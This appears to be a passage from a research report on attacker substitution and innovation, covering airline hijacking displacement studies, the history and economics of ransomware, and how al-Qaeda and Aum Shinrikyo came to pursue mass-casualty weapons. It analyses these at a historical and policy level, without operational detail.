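Most hijackers were not terrorists. According to Landes, 96% of those who hijacked American aircraft in 1969 were trying to reach Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) analysed 826 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985. They classified 123 as terrorist because the hijackers had used or threatened violence for a political, economic, religious or social goal.

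Dugan and colleagues measured the days between each hijacking attempt and the next. They then estimated how new policies changed the hazard, roughly the chance of another attempt on a given day if none has occurred since the last one. They could not isolate the effect of metal detectors because, within a month of the new screening rules, the United States and Cuba had agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and American airports had begun posting police at passenger checkpoints.

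After these three measures, the hazard of a non-terrorist hijacking was about 63% lower. The hazard of a terrorist hijacking was about 47% lower, but with so few cases this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The policies therefore clearly deterred ordinary hijackers, but may or may not have deterred terrorists. Dugan and colleagues went further and concluded that the policies had not deterred terrorists, though they acknowledge that the difference between the two groups is only weak evidence that terrorists respond less.

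Terrorists had no reason to switch to another kind of attack if they kept hijacking aircraft as often as before. If they hijacked about half as often, as the uncertain estimate suggests, some may well have turned to kidnapping. Dugan and colleagues could not check this because they too counted only hijackings.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, came closer to following the same attackers over time. They selected terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports introduced metal detectors, and examined what they did afterwards. Using the Global Terrorism Database, which covers both domestic and transnational attacks, they compared the level and trend of attacks before and after the change, separately for kinds of attack, targets and weapons. They found displacement towards some alternatives and a fall in others.

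### Why the studies disagree

The four studies counted different things and grouped attackers differently.

| Study | Attacks counted | Attackers | Change after screening began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landes | Hijackings of American aircraft | All hijackers together | Large fall |
| Enders and Sandler | Several kinds of transnational attack | All attackers together | Fewer hijackings, more kidnappings and assassinations |
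| Dugan and colleagues | Hijackings worldwide | Terrorists and others separately | Clear fall among non-terrorists, uncertain among terrorists |
| Hsu and Apel | Many kinds of terrorist attack | Groups that had already attacked aviation | Some alternatives rose, others fell |

The results conflict less than they appear to. Neither Landes nor Dugan's team could have found substitution into kidnapping, because neither had data on kidnapping. Enders and Sandler could find it, but only in worldwide totals. Those totals would look the same whether one group switched from hijacking to kidnapping or one group gave up hijacking and an unrelated group started kidnapping in the same year.

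The size of the fall suggests that this happened to some extent. Landes counted about 15 hijackings a quarter worldwide between 1968 and 1972, for all motives, so a fall of 14 a quarter would be nearly all of them. At that rate, the hijackings prevented in a little over two years would outnumber all the terrorist hijackings that Dugan and colleagues identified in almost four decades. Most of the would-be hijackers must therefore have wanted a ransom, an escape or a flight to Cuba, and there is little reason to think that they turned to assassination instead.

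Some terrorists may still have switched from hijacking to kidnapping. But the 14 hijackings and the 19 other attacks were probably mostly the work of different people. The number of transnational attacks also varied widely from year to year, which makes it harder to attribute a shift of a few attacks per quarter to metal detectors. State Department figures reprinted by Sandler show 264 attacks in 1971, 558 in 1972 and 345 in 1973.

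Hsu and Apel's design avoids much of this problem, so its mixed result deserves more weight than the worldwide totals. But the design starts with groups that had already attacked aviation, so it leaves out any group that the screening may have kept from taking up hijacking later.

Research on other counterterrorism measures has mostly found little displacement. Hsu (2011) examined three such measures in a doctoral thesis, *Unstoppable?*, and in most cases found no switch to other weapons, targets or kinds of attack. Perry, Apel and colleagues (2016) found that the barrier Israel began building in the West Bank in 2002, together with related security operations, reduced suicide bombings and other attacks with little if any apparent displacement. In *An Evaluation of Displacement and Diffusion Effects*, Yang and Jen (2017) studied a police operation against radical environmentalists and found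 that attacks fell in adjacent areas too.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to a much larger increase in security. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018) compared the years before and after, using data from 1994 to 2013, and found that attacks on American targets fell both at home and abroad. Attacks abroad should have risen if the added security had merely pushed terrorists to other countries. They suggest that most foreign groups hostile to the United States were occupied with local conflicts and operated mainly in their own countries. Such groups lost little when the United States became harder to reach, so they had no need to replace attacks there with attacks on American targets elsewhere.

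The attacks that still took place abroad were more often deadly. *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), by the same researchers, found that the share of attacks on American targets overseas that killed someone rose from 23% to about 64%. Much of the increase came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and without those two countries it was 18 percentage points. The number of deadly attacks may not have risen, since the total number of attacks had fallen. Terrorists may have put more effort into fewer attacks, or weaker groups may have stopped attacking.

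Hsu and McDowall had also tested whether stronger security makes attacks on the protected targets more violent. They found that attacks on aviation and American diplomatic targets between 1970 and 2001 did not become deadlier after governments improved security, according to the University at Albany.

### When an option opens instead

All these studies examine what happens when an option closes, whereas a capability jump opens one. For a perfectly informed attacker who followed the choice rule, opening an option would reverse the effect of closing it. A hijacker who turned to kidnapping when airports installed metal detectors would go back to hijacking if airports removed the detectors. Real offenders can depart a great deal from this pattern.

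Studies of blocked crime don't show how many people a new criminal opportunity would attract, mainly because they begin with people who are already committing the crime. Suppose 100 people rob cash machines. The banks improve their security, after which 25 of the robbers turn to another crime and 75 stop. The 75 who stopped had robbed only because cash machines made it easy. If another crime became equally easy, many of them might take it up, along with others who had never robbed anyone. The fact that most of the robbers stopped therefore doesn't show that offenders are set in their ways.

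Closing opportunities for crime usually reduces the total amount of crime, because offenders often don't replace a blocked crime with another. This low displacement is also a reason to worry about new opportunities, which should usually increase the total. If offenders always replaced blocked crimes, the amount of crime would depend only on how many offenders there were, and a new opportunity would only change which crimes they committed. The criminologist Nick Tilley makes the point by asking whether crime would go up if every existing security measure disappeared, and few people would say no.

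The finding that displaced crime is usually smaller than the reduction does not carry over to new options either. When an option closes, offenders are left with alternatives they had previously passed over, usually because these paid less or were harder, and many decide the alternatives are not worth it. An offender who gains a new option can keep doing what they did before, and will switch only if the new option seems better.

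Research shows that offenders prefer targets and methods close to those they know, so existing attackers will probably first use a new capability for something close to their current work. This is less certain if the tool supplies the skill they lack. A burglar who has to learn a new trade may give up, but might not if software did most of the work.

Another lesson for judging a new tool is to look beyond the kind of attack it most obviously helps. If Enders and Sandler had counted only hijackings, they would have seen an unqualified success. Similarly, someone who counts only phishing emails could miss attackers moving from phishing to blackmail.

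Sandler also distinguishes between measures that block one kind of attack and measures that reduce terrorists' resources. A barrier to one kind of attack makes the others easier by comparison, which encourages terrorists to switch to them. A group with less money or fewer members has to cut back on everything. By the same reasoning, a tool that helps with only one kind of attack should draw attackers towards it, perhaps away from others. A tool that saves labour on every kind of attack works more like extra money, and could increase all of them.

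Airport screening began on a known date and affected every passenger, whether or not they had heard about it, but a new option may go unused until somebody notices it. Sandler notes that news reports let terrorist groups quickly copy each other's ways around security measures.

A hijacking in November 1971 opened a new option for other hijackers. A man using the name D. B. Cooper took over an airliner, demanded $200,000 and parachuted out with the money. The authorities never found him. He had shown that the crime could work with technology that had existed for decades. Seventeen more hijackers tried the same thing, demanding over $300,000 on average, and all of them failed. Three died in the attempt, and the eleven who went to prison received sentences averaging 43 years. By the end of 1972 the attempts had stopped.

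In a 1986 study of imitation among hijackers, described by Dugan and colleagues, Holden found that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two further attempts on average, typically within a month or two, while failed ones led to none. Dugan's group found a similar pattern in worldwide data. Another hijacking became more likely after several successes close together, but not after several attempts close together when failures were counted too.

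The mix of objectives also changed over these years. More hijackers demanded money, and the share of American hijackers trying to reach Cuba fell from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972, partly because word spread of how Cuba treated them. Individual hijackers may not have changed their aims. Holden found that successful hijackings prompted only further hijackings of the same kind, whether for ransom or for transport. This pattern is more consistent with new people copying a crime that suited them than with the same people changing their minds. But the hijacking records do not show what Cooper's seventeen imitators would have done if they had never heard of him.

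## How new ways of getting paid changed ransomware

Cooper's imitators could hijack an aircraft but not get away with the money. The first criminals to hold computer files to ransom had a similar problem, which took more than twenty years to solve. Ransomware now brings in more than $800 million a year, and the usual victim, once someone with a home computer, is now a hospital, a software company or a law firm.

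Will Lyne, the Metropolitan Police's cyber chief, and Jamie MacColl argue in *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 article for the British defence think tank RUSI, that new business models changed ransomware far more than new technology did. In their view, criminals innovate when they have to, typically because they have lost an old source of income. A rival explanation is that cryptocurrency made the business possible by letting criminals collect ransoms without a bank. Most of the changes have known dates, so we can test these explanations by checking what happened just before each one.

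### A lock but no way to collect

In December 1989 a man named Popp distributed some 20,000 floppy disks containing a program about the risk of catching AIDS, according to Kaspersky's *The Ransomware Plague of 2016*. After the user restarted the computer 90 times, the program scrambled the computer's files and demanded a "licence fee" of $189, payable by cheque to Panama. The scheme, now called the AIDS Trojan, failed. The key to unscramble the files was inside the program, so anyone who analysed its code could undo the damage without paying.

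In *Cryptovirology* (1996), the computer scientists Adam Young and Moti Yung described how to remove that weakness. Their design used public-key encryption, in which one key locks data and a different key unlocks it. The malicious program carries only the locking key, so victims can't find the unlocking key by studying the program. Each victim also needs a different piece of information to recover their files, so one who pays can't help the others. Young and Yung built a working version and tested it on a Macintosh. They suggested that attackers might one day extort electronic money, which was then still mostly an idea, or demand a confidential file instead.

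Criminals made little use of the design for years. In *Cryptovirology: The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware* (2017), Young and Yung recalled that some people had told them no victim would ever pay. Others had said the attack gained a criminal no more than deleting the victim's hard drive would.

In *Ransomware*, Hampton and Baig (2015) give a better reason for the delay. In the 2000s criminals made good money from infected computers by stealing banking passwords or renting the machines out to send spam. Both worked only as long as the victim noticed nothing. An extortionist had to announce the attack, deal with each victim and collect the money through a payment company, which Hampton and Baig describe as too complicated and risky.

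GPCode, the first criminal program to follow the 1996 idea, appeared around 2005. Many versions had mistakes that let victims recover their files. But Hampton and Baig, who compared ransomware strains, report that a version from November 2010 had strong encryption and secure keys. Extortion had still not become common by then, even though some criminals had encryption that victims could not break.

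Meanwhile, other criminals were selling fake antivirus software, frightening people into paying by card to remove viruses that did not exist. In 2011 a crackdown on the card-payment services behind these sales ended the fraud almost overnight. Extortion became profitable around 2012. Reveton, an extortion program from that year, locked people out of their computers without encrypting anything and collected money through semi-anonymous payment services.

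### Bitcoin and the $300 ransom

CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, was the first of the 29 ransomware strains in Hampton and Baig's comparison to accept bitcoin, though it also accepted an older form of payment. About three-quarters of the strains that followed supported cryptocurrency. More than half of the 29 dated from the last two years of the study period, which began in 1989. Hampton and Baig chose strains that security blogs mentioned often, so these figures cover well-known programs and are weak evidence of how many crimes were committed.

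Bitcoin payments can be traced, although they have been described as untraceable. Transactions appear on a public ledger, which investigators sometimes use to identify criminals or recover a ransom. Bitcoin's main advantage for extortionists was that nobody could reverse a payment, so they didn't need money mules, unlike the password thieves Herley describes.

Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) notes that ransomware payments are still mostly in bitcoin, even though much other cryptocurrency activity has moved to stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency. Criminals may have stuck with bitcoin because the companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them, and often do when they learn of a crime.

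At first, most ransomware that took payment in Bitcoin still infected whoever happened to open the wrong file, and demanded what a private person might pay. Kaspersky put the average ransom in 2016 at about $300.

### From individuals to organisations

In 2016 the Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center in Los Angeles paid $17,000 in bitcoin to recover its systems. A criminal charging individuals $300 each would have needed 57 payments to earn as much. Young and Yung describe a spiral in which news coverage of attacks on organisations attracted more criminals, much as reports of Cooper's escape had attracted hijackers.

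Hampton and Baig warned in 2015 that large companies would have to deal with ransomware if the financial model made them worth attacking. They thought at the time that corporate backups protected against many threats. To get past such defences, criminals began to run attacks by hand. They would spend days or weeks inside a company's network, look for the most important data and set a ransom to suit the victim. Lyne and MacColl list manual attacks and the switch from targeting individuals to targeting organisations among six changes that made ransomware a serious business in the late 2010s.

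The rule for choosing between attacks explains the switch. In the worked example of the large firm and the hundred small ones, the target changed because costs fell. Here each attack cost more, because a person had to do work that a program had done before, but the expected gain rose much more. Because the mix of targets changed, this counts as a change of choice, and the criminals needed no new way of breaking in.

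Ransomware criminals changed how they divided the work. Under an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply the ransomware to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds with them. A review, *Ransomware: Extortion Is My Business*, puts the affiliates' usual share at about 70% of the ransom. Other specialists sell stolen access to companies' networks, negotiate with victims or launder the money. One group, Conti, at one point had between 65 and 100 salaried staff and an HR department, according to RUSI's *Organised Cybercrime*.

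An affiliate doesn't need to know how to write ransomware or launder money, so this arrangement should make it easier for new people to enter the trade. RUSI's researchers believe that the profits have drawn more people in. It is hard to say how many, because affiliates often move between groups and an experienced bank-fraud gang can become an affiliate. A growing number of groups is therefore weak evidence that new people are joining.

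Only some attackers have focused on the largest companies. In *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks and negotiate, described ransomware groups as split between two strategies. Ransomware-as-a-service groups such as Akira attack many mid-sized companies cheaply and demand smaller ransoms, which victims pay more often than average. Other groups spend heavily on attacks against a few large enterprises. The gang in the worked example had to choose between these strategies, but different gangs can make different choices.

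### Threatening to publish

A company with good backups can restore its files without paying a ransom. In 2019, a group called Maze began to steal files before encrypting them, so it could demand payment both for restoring the encrypted data and for keeping the stolen data unpublished. This is called double extortion, and backups don't stop the group from publishing what it stole.

Other groups copied the method and set up websites where they named victims and published samples of their data. Some also threatened to contact the victim's business partners or flood its website with traffic. By the last quarter of 2025, attackers were stealing data in 94% of the cases Coveware handled and encrypting it in 68%, according to the company's quarterly report *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026).

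Double extortion changed which victims were valuable. A hospital or a factory pays because it can't operate without its computers. A law firm can survive a few days without them, but it may permanently lose its clients' trust if their secrets are leaked.

Once the threat to publish stolen data was enough to make victims pay, attackers could skip the encryption. A group called CL0P did this on a large scale from 2021. It exploited flaws in widely used business software, mostly file-transfer tools, to steal data from many of the software's users at once. Coveware estimates how many of these victims paid.

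| Year | Software | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Accellion | More than 100 | Nearly 25% |
| 2023 | GoAnywhere | 100 to 150 | Nearly 20% |
| 2023 | MOVEit | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% |
| 2024 | Cleo | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded |
| 2025 | Oracle E-Business Suite | No estimate | Among the lowest of the five |

Coveware's figures suggest that CL0P may have earned more from the MOVEit campaign than from the Accellion campaign, even though a much smaller share of victims paid. If 2.5% of MOVEit's victims paid, that is 50 to 75 organisations, compared with perhaps 25 or 30 for Accellion. Coveware nevertheless concludes that the economics got worse with each campaign, and Lyne and MacColl cite signs that CL0P struggled to deal with so many MOVEit victims at once.

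Victims had good reasons to stop paying for silence. Even if they pay, they usually have to notify regulators, and they can't check whether the criminals have deleted anything. When police took down the LockBit group in February 2024, they found that it had kept data belonging to victims who had paid. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (Coveware, 2026) describes a similar case from June 2026. Someone reportedly paid criminals to delete data stolen from customers of Klue, a software company, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of it.

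Some groups responded by choosing victims with more secrets to protect. The Silent Ransom Group, which specialises in American law firms, phones staff, poses as IT support and persuades them to hand over access. In a few cases its members have entered an office posing as technicians and copied files from the firm's computers. According to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), several groups now research individual senior partners using the profiles on their firms' websites. Coveware expects these attacks to affect most of the 100 largest American law firms. A leak of the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats has since exposed the names of several victims that had paid to keep their attacks secret.

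### How much victims pay

Ransomware groups are reporting more victims than ever. The security company GuidePoint counted 2,760 in the third quarter of 2026. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) gives a count of 2,627 by the research firm Comparitech, also a record. These counts depend largely on the criminals' own announcements, and a group may invent victims to look successful or leave out those who paid quickly.

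Total revenue has changed much less. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found about $820 million in ransoms for 2025, which Bashir (2026) reports as an 8% fall and the second annual decline in a row. But this compares a first count for 2025 with a revised count for 2024. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the 2024 count rose from $813 million to $892 million as Chainalysis linked more payments to ransomware groups. Chainalysis expects the 2025 count to rise to about $900 million in the same way, which would mean revenue did not fall.

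Published payment rates vary, but they all suggest that about half or more of ransomware victims now refuse to pay. Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid. According to Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, GuidePoint's rate comes from 29 negotiations, about six of which ended in payment. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that 69% of victims refused.

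| Whose figures | Basis | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 2026 survey of victims with encrypted data | 48% |
| Verizon, cited by Trent | Data breaches involving ransomware, 2026 report | 31% |
| Chainalysis, cited by The Record | Traced payments and claimed attacks, 2025 | 28% |
| GuidePoint, cited by Hinton | 29 negotiations, third quarter of 2026 | 21% |
| Coveware | Its own cases, third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% |

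It is also unclear whether the share of victims who pay is falling. Sophos's 48% is close to its average for the past four years. Chainalysis's rate, by contrast, fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and then to 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Coveware's rate had already been moving between 25% and 35% before it fell to about 20% at the end of 2025. Rates of 64% and 35% can't both be right for the same group of victims, so the sudden drop in Chainalysis's rate may partly reflect how it counts attacks.

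Estimates of ransom size differ even more between sources. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that Chainalysis's median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. The median in Sophos's survey was $769,000. Payment tracing picks up small ransoms from victims who would never hire a negotiator or qualify for a survey of organisations with at least 100 employees.

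Coveware's figures fluctuate from quarter to quarter. The early 2026 figures come from Coveware by Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026), which warns that the company's cases are not a representative sample of the market.

| Quarter | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | $591,988 | $325,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $680,000 | $300,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
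| Third quarter of 2026 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment nearly tripled while the median halved. Coveware attributes the high average to a few very large payments for stolen data, many of them by law firms. Only 15% of victims paid that quarter when attackers threatened to publish their data but had not encrypted it. A group can therefore profit from threats that usually fail, as long as a few victims pay very large sums.

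Most victims are still much smaller than the ones in the news. Companies with 11 to 1,000 employees made up 69% of Coveware's cases in the last quarter of 2025 and 54% in the second quarter of 2026. The most common sectors among its cases in the second quarter of 2026 were software, healthcare and professional services.

Police figures would be a useful check, but Britain's National Crime Agency believes that fewer than 10% of ransomware incidents are reported to law enforcement. Nearly all the other figures come from companies that sell protection, tracing or advice to victims. These figures aren't necessarily wrong, but Coveware, for example, gets part of its income from clients who want to know whether to pay.

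### Lost income or a new way to collect

Neither of two explanations for how ransomware changed fits all the dates. One is that criminals innovate when an old source of income closes, so each change should follow a fall in revenue. The other is that cryptocurrency made extortion practical, in which case there should have been little of it before 2013 and a great deal soon afterwards.

| Change | Had income fallen first? | Did it depend on cryptocurrency? |
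|---|---|---|
| Locked computers, around 2012 | Yes, for sellers of fake antivirus software | No |
| Bitcoin ransoms, 2013 | No sign of it | Yes |
| Attacks on organisations, from about 2016 | No sign of it | Probably, for large ransoms |
| Double extortion, 2019 | No, payment rates were at their peak | Only as a way to collect |
| Large-scale data theft without encryption, 2021 | Perhaps, as payment rates had begun to fall | Only as a way to collect |

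The 2011 crackdown on card payments is the best evidence for Lyne and MacColl's view. One way of taking money from frightened computer users closed, and another replaced it within about a year. But nobody has shown that the same people ran both, and the worldwide totals for hijacking and kidnapping had the same weakness.

Double extortion, in which attackers encrypt a victim's data and also threaten to publish it, is the hardest change to explain as a response to falling payments. Maze introduced the threat to publish in 2019, when Coveware's payment rate peaked at around 85%, according to *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*, a news article about its figures. Some of Maze's own victims may still have refused to pay because they had backups, which an average would hide.

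Lyne and MacColl do allow for this, writing that criminals also innovate when it would increase their profit. Lyne told ITPro for *Ransomware cartels are fragmenting into volatile splinter groups* that criminals change their methods when they earn less "or they spy an opportunity to make more money". This broader claim is more plausible but much harder to refute, because almost any change in a profitable crime would fit it. The narrower claim, that criminals usually innovate because they have lost income, clearly fits only one of the five changes.

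Recent events don't much support the narrower claim either. In February 2026 Coveware predicted that groups would return to encryption because so few victims paid to keep stolen data private. By October it was reporting a further move towards data theft alone, though it still expected some groups to return to encryption. Data theft is so cheap that attackers can accept a low payment rate. Sophos's survey, by contrast, found that attackers managed to encrypt data in 56% of attacks, up from 50% a year earlier.

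The cryptocurrency explanation has problems too. Extortion was already growing in 2012, before any of the strains Hampton and Baig studied took bitcoin. Bitcoin dates from 2009, so criminals took about four years to start using it for extortion. For at least three years after CryptoLocker, the typical ransom was still a few hundred dollars, which other payment services could have handled.

Cryptocurrency mattered more for the later attacks that demanded large ransoms from companies. The payment services that Reveton used might have handled thousands of small payments, but a company probably could not have sent $1 million through them. The fake antivirus trade also shows how quickly a business can collapse when it relies on payment companies that can cut it off. Without irreversible payments that no company controls, ransomware would probably have remained a small crime against individuals,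 and payment companies could have cut it off too.

Both explanations can be right, because cryptocurrency removed a limit on how much criminals could collect, while new business models determined whom they collected it from. Lyne and MacColl list cryptocurrency among their six drivers, so they differ from the rival view mainly in emphasis. Their best-supported claim is that a better means of attack is not enough. Young and Yung's lock went almost unused for years because criminals had easier ways to make money and no good way to collect a ransom. Similarly, Lyne and MacColl expect AI-run ransomware to spread slowly because existing methods still make money.

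### Still after money

Attackers' objective is still mainly money, though demands have grown from Popp's $189 to the Silent Ransom Group's millions. Young and Yung's other idea, demanding secret information as the ransom, would have been closer to a new objective, but it has not become common. Politics has occasionally played a part, and some ransomware groups have links to people close to governments. Conti's business was extortion, but some members' statements in support of Vladimir Putin caused a split, after which its internal files leaked in 2022.

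Ransomware's victims changed as attackers found new sources of leverage. A program that locks family photographs threatens anyone with a computer. Encrypting a whole network hurts organisations that can't stop work, such as hospitals, and stealing files hurts those that depend on confidentiality, such as law firms. Attackers have wanted money since 1989, so an analyst who looked only at their goals would have seen no reason to warn law firms. If Coveware is right that some groups will go back to encryption, the danger should shift again, towards organisations that can't stop work and have poor backups.

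## How groups come to want mass-casualty weapons, and why few pursue them

Examples of attackers changing their aims are easier to find in political and religious violence than in ransomware. A few groups have come to want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons that might kill thousands of people, and two of them left good evidence of how their aims changed.

People may begin to want a mass-casualty weapon when they learn that it exists, that they could get it, or that their enemies fear it. Falling costs do not explain how this ambition starts, because an attacker must think of a weapon before comparing it with other options.

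### Al-Qaeda and its enemy's fears

After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. Their files included a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, another of the group's leaders, had sent Atif on 15 April 1999 after reading most of a book about biological and chemical weapons.

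René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reprinted part of the message in *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* (2009), an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Zawahiri wrote of such weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had repeatedly said it feared the weapons were simple to make from easily available materials.

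Zawahiri may have been thinking of a television broadcast in November 1997, when the US defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of the scene was reportedly found later in Afghanistan. George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead attributed al-Qaeda's interest to a Japanese cult's 1995 nerve gas attack. In either case, al-Qaeda would have got the idea from public events, without any new technology.

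Zawahiri gathered from his enemy's fears that the weapons were worth having and easy to make. They were not easy to make, but al-Qaeda planned as if they were. In May 1999 he and Atif started a programme, codenamed "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* quotes an article in which Cullison calls this a "proposed start-up budget", so the group may have spent more afterwards. But a few years earlier it had been prepared to pay $1.5 million for uranium, which suggests that it budgeted so little for biological weapons because it expected them to be cheap.

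Zawahiri thought hiring a specialist would be the quickest and cheapest way to proceed. The first, a Pakistani microbiologist named Abdur Rauf Ahmed, achieved little and complained about the lack of money, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. The invasion forced Sufaat to abandon his laboratory in late 2001. He tried to start again in Indonesia, but the scientist he approached there refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested him that December.

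Accounts differ on how far the programme had got. American and Malaysian security officials told the Associated Press that it was still in its early "conceptual stages" (Sullivan 2004, *Afghan War Curbs al-Qaeda Arms Program*). A US commission concluded in 2005 that it was further ahead than intelligence agencies had first estimated. Harmouch (2025) writes in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains, but Pita and Gunaratna, who interviewed intelligence officers involved in questioning Rauf, report that he never obtained a dangerous one. Even Harmouch accepts that the project had not produced a usable weapon by the time of the invasion.

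Al-Qaeda never solved its shortage of specialists. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD*, a chemical engineer with no formal training in biological or nuclear weapons ended up in charge of its weapons programme.

Zawahiri's message is good evidence that learning about a weapon can make a group want it, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the story. But al-Qaeda had sought uranium by early 1994, and in 1998 its leader, Osama bin Laden, declared it a religious duty to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The group also bombed two American embassies in Africa that year. It already wanted to do enormous harm, and took only a new method from the alarm about biological weapons.

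### A deterrent or a weapon

A group may want a weapon without having decided to use it. Wesley (2005), in *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, drew on a manuscript that purports to come from a member of al-Qaeda's leadership council. According to this account, the leaders first wanted a deterrent against the United States, and preferred nuclear weapons because these would be the most convincing. They disagreed about how others would react to an attack with such a weapon, and worried about the response of the country they attacked, sympathisers abroad and perhaps some of their own members. They planned to get the weapons first and decide later what to do with them.

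If the manuscript is authentic, al-Qaeda's intent depended partly on what it could acquire. An analyst who estimates capability and intent separately would miss this, because the leaders had not yet decided whether to attack.

Wesley argues that the group later moved away from deterrence. In the late 1990s it took up chemical weapons, which were far less destructive than nuclear ones, and trained recruits to use them. Its aim may have changed, or it may have turned to the weapons it could get, since uranium dealers had apparently cheated it several times. A group that can't get a deterrent may settle for weapons that are useful only for attacks, in which case the weapons available would have influenced its aim.

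The idea of deterrence persisted. Bin Laden claimed in November 2001 to have chemical and nuclear weapons "as a deterrent", although neither programme was advanced enough to deter anyone. Saif al-Adel, whom Harmouch calls al-Qaeda's de facto leader, argued in a 2023 book that the group had to possess such weapons, but that their use would depend on what the enemy did.

### Aum Shinrikyo's aims and its weapons

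Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had far more money and technical training than al-Qaeda's "Yogurt" programme. Before the attack, it had spent years trying to make biological weapons. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed these efforts from interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of their research, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

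The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in the mid-1980s. At first he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and only they would survive, and eventually that they should bring it about. Meanwhile, in 1988, a follower drowned by accident and the leaders secretly disposed of the body. Members then murdered the man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son.

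In February 1990 Aum ran candidates for the Japanese parliament, spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. In Bleek's view, this humiliation prompted the group to shift from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. Asahara then ordered his followers to obtain a deadly toxin.

On this account, Aum's aims led it to the weapons. But Asahara had first heard of the toxin the year before, when he was planning to have the lawyer killed and asked his disciples to name the most potent poison. He remembered it when he wanted to punish a whole society.

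The events of 1990 also leave it unclear whether Aum Shinrikyo adopted the aim of mass destruction before it began work on weapons. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the cult set up its biological laboratories in March and April. In April Asahara announced that mass destruction was needed to purify the world. The doctrine may therefore have justified a project that had already begun. The CIA's 1995 memo *Possible Threats by Aum Shinrikyo to US Interests* describes the cult as a vehicle for Asahara's lifelong ambition to gain political power in Japan, which would make even the apocalypse a means to that end.

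Given the earlier murders and the election defeat, Asahara would probably have turned to some form of mass violence whatever he knew about poisons, but his knowledge influenced the form it took. Each crime also made the next one easier. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the killings and attacks themselves, and Bleek argues that this weakened their inhibitions and made it hard for them to leave, because they were all implicated.

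Aum's biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 appear to have harmed no one. Some members accidentally exposed themselves to what they had made and suffered no ill effects. The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. Danzig said at the report's launch that growing bacteria takes hands-on experience, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Rosenau had already argued in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that if a group with so much money, staff and motivation failed, biological weapons must be much harder to make than many people claimed.

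### What Aum gave up

Asahara concluded from the failures that the Americans had deliberately exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his away from weapons that might have worked. Bleek doubts that Washington planned this, but Asahara may have been right about the effect.

Aum could have attacked with conventional weapons. It had bought assault rifles, a military helicopter, and equipment to manufacture more rifles. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2026 CTC Sentinel article by the national security analyst Peter Bergen, notes that Aum's scientists killed 13 people with nerve gas in a crowded subway, while Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 with guns at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Aum might have killed more people if it had spent the same years preparing armed attacks, but it might also have bungled them, because it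 showed the same short attention span in buying arms as in its biological work.

A group that chooses an ambitious attack over a simpler one can pose less danger to the public if the ambitious attack is likely enough to fail. Suppose a group has the resources for one attack. A shooting has a 50% chance of succeeding and would kill 20 people, so the expected number of deaths is 10. A biological attack has a 1% chance of succeeding and would kill 500, so the expected number is 5, half as many. But if a new tool raises the biological attack's chance of success to 4%, the expected number rises to 20, twice as many as from the shooting. With these invented figures, choosing the biological attack reduces expected deaths only while its chance of success is below 2%.

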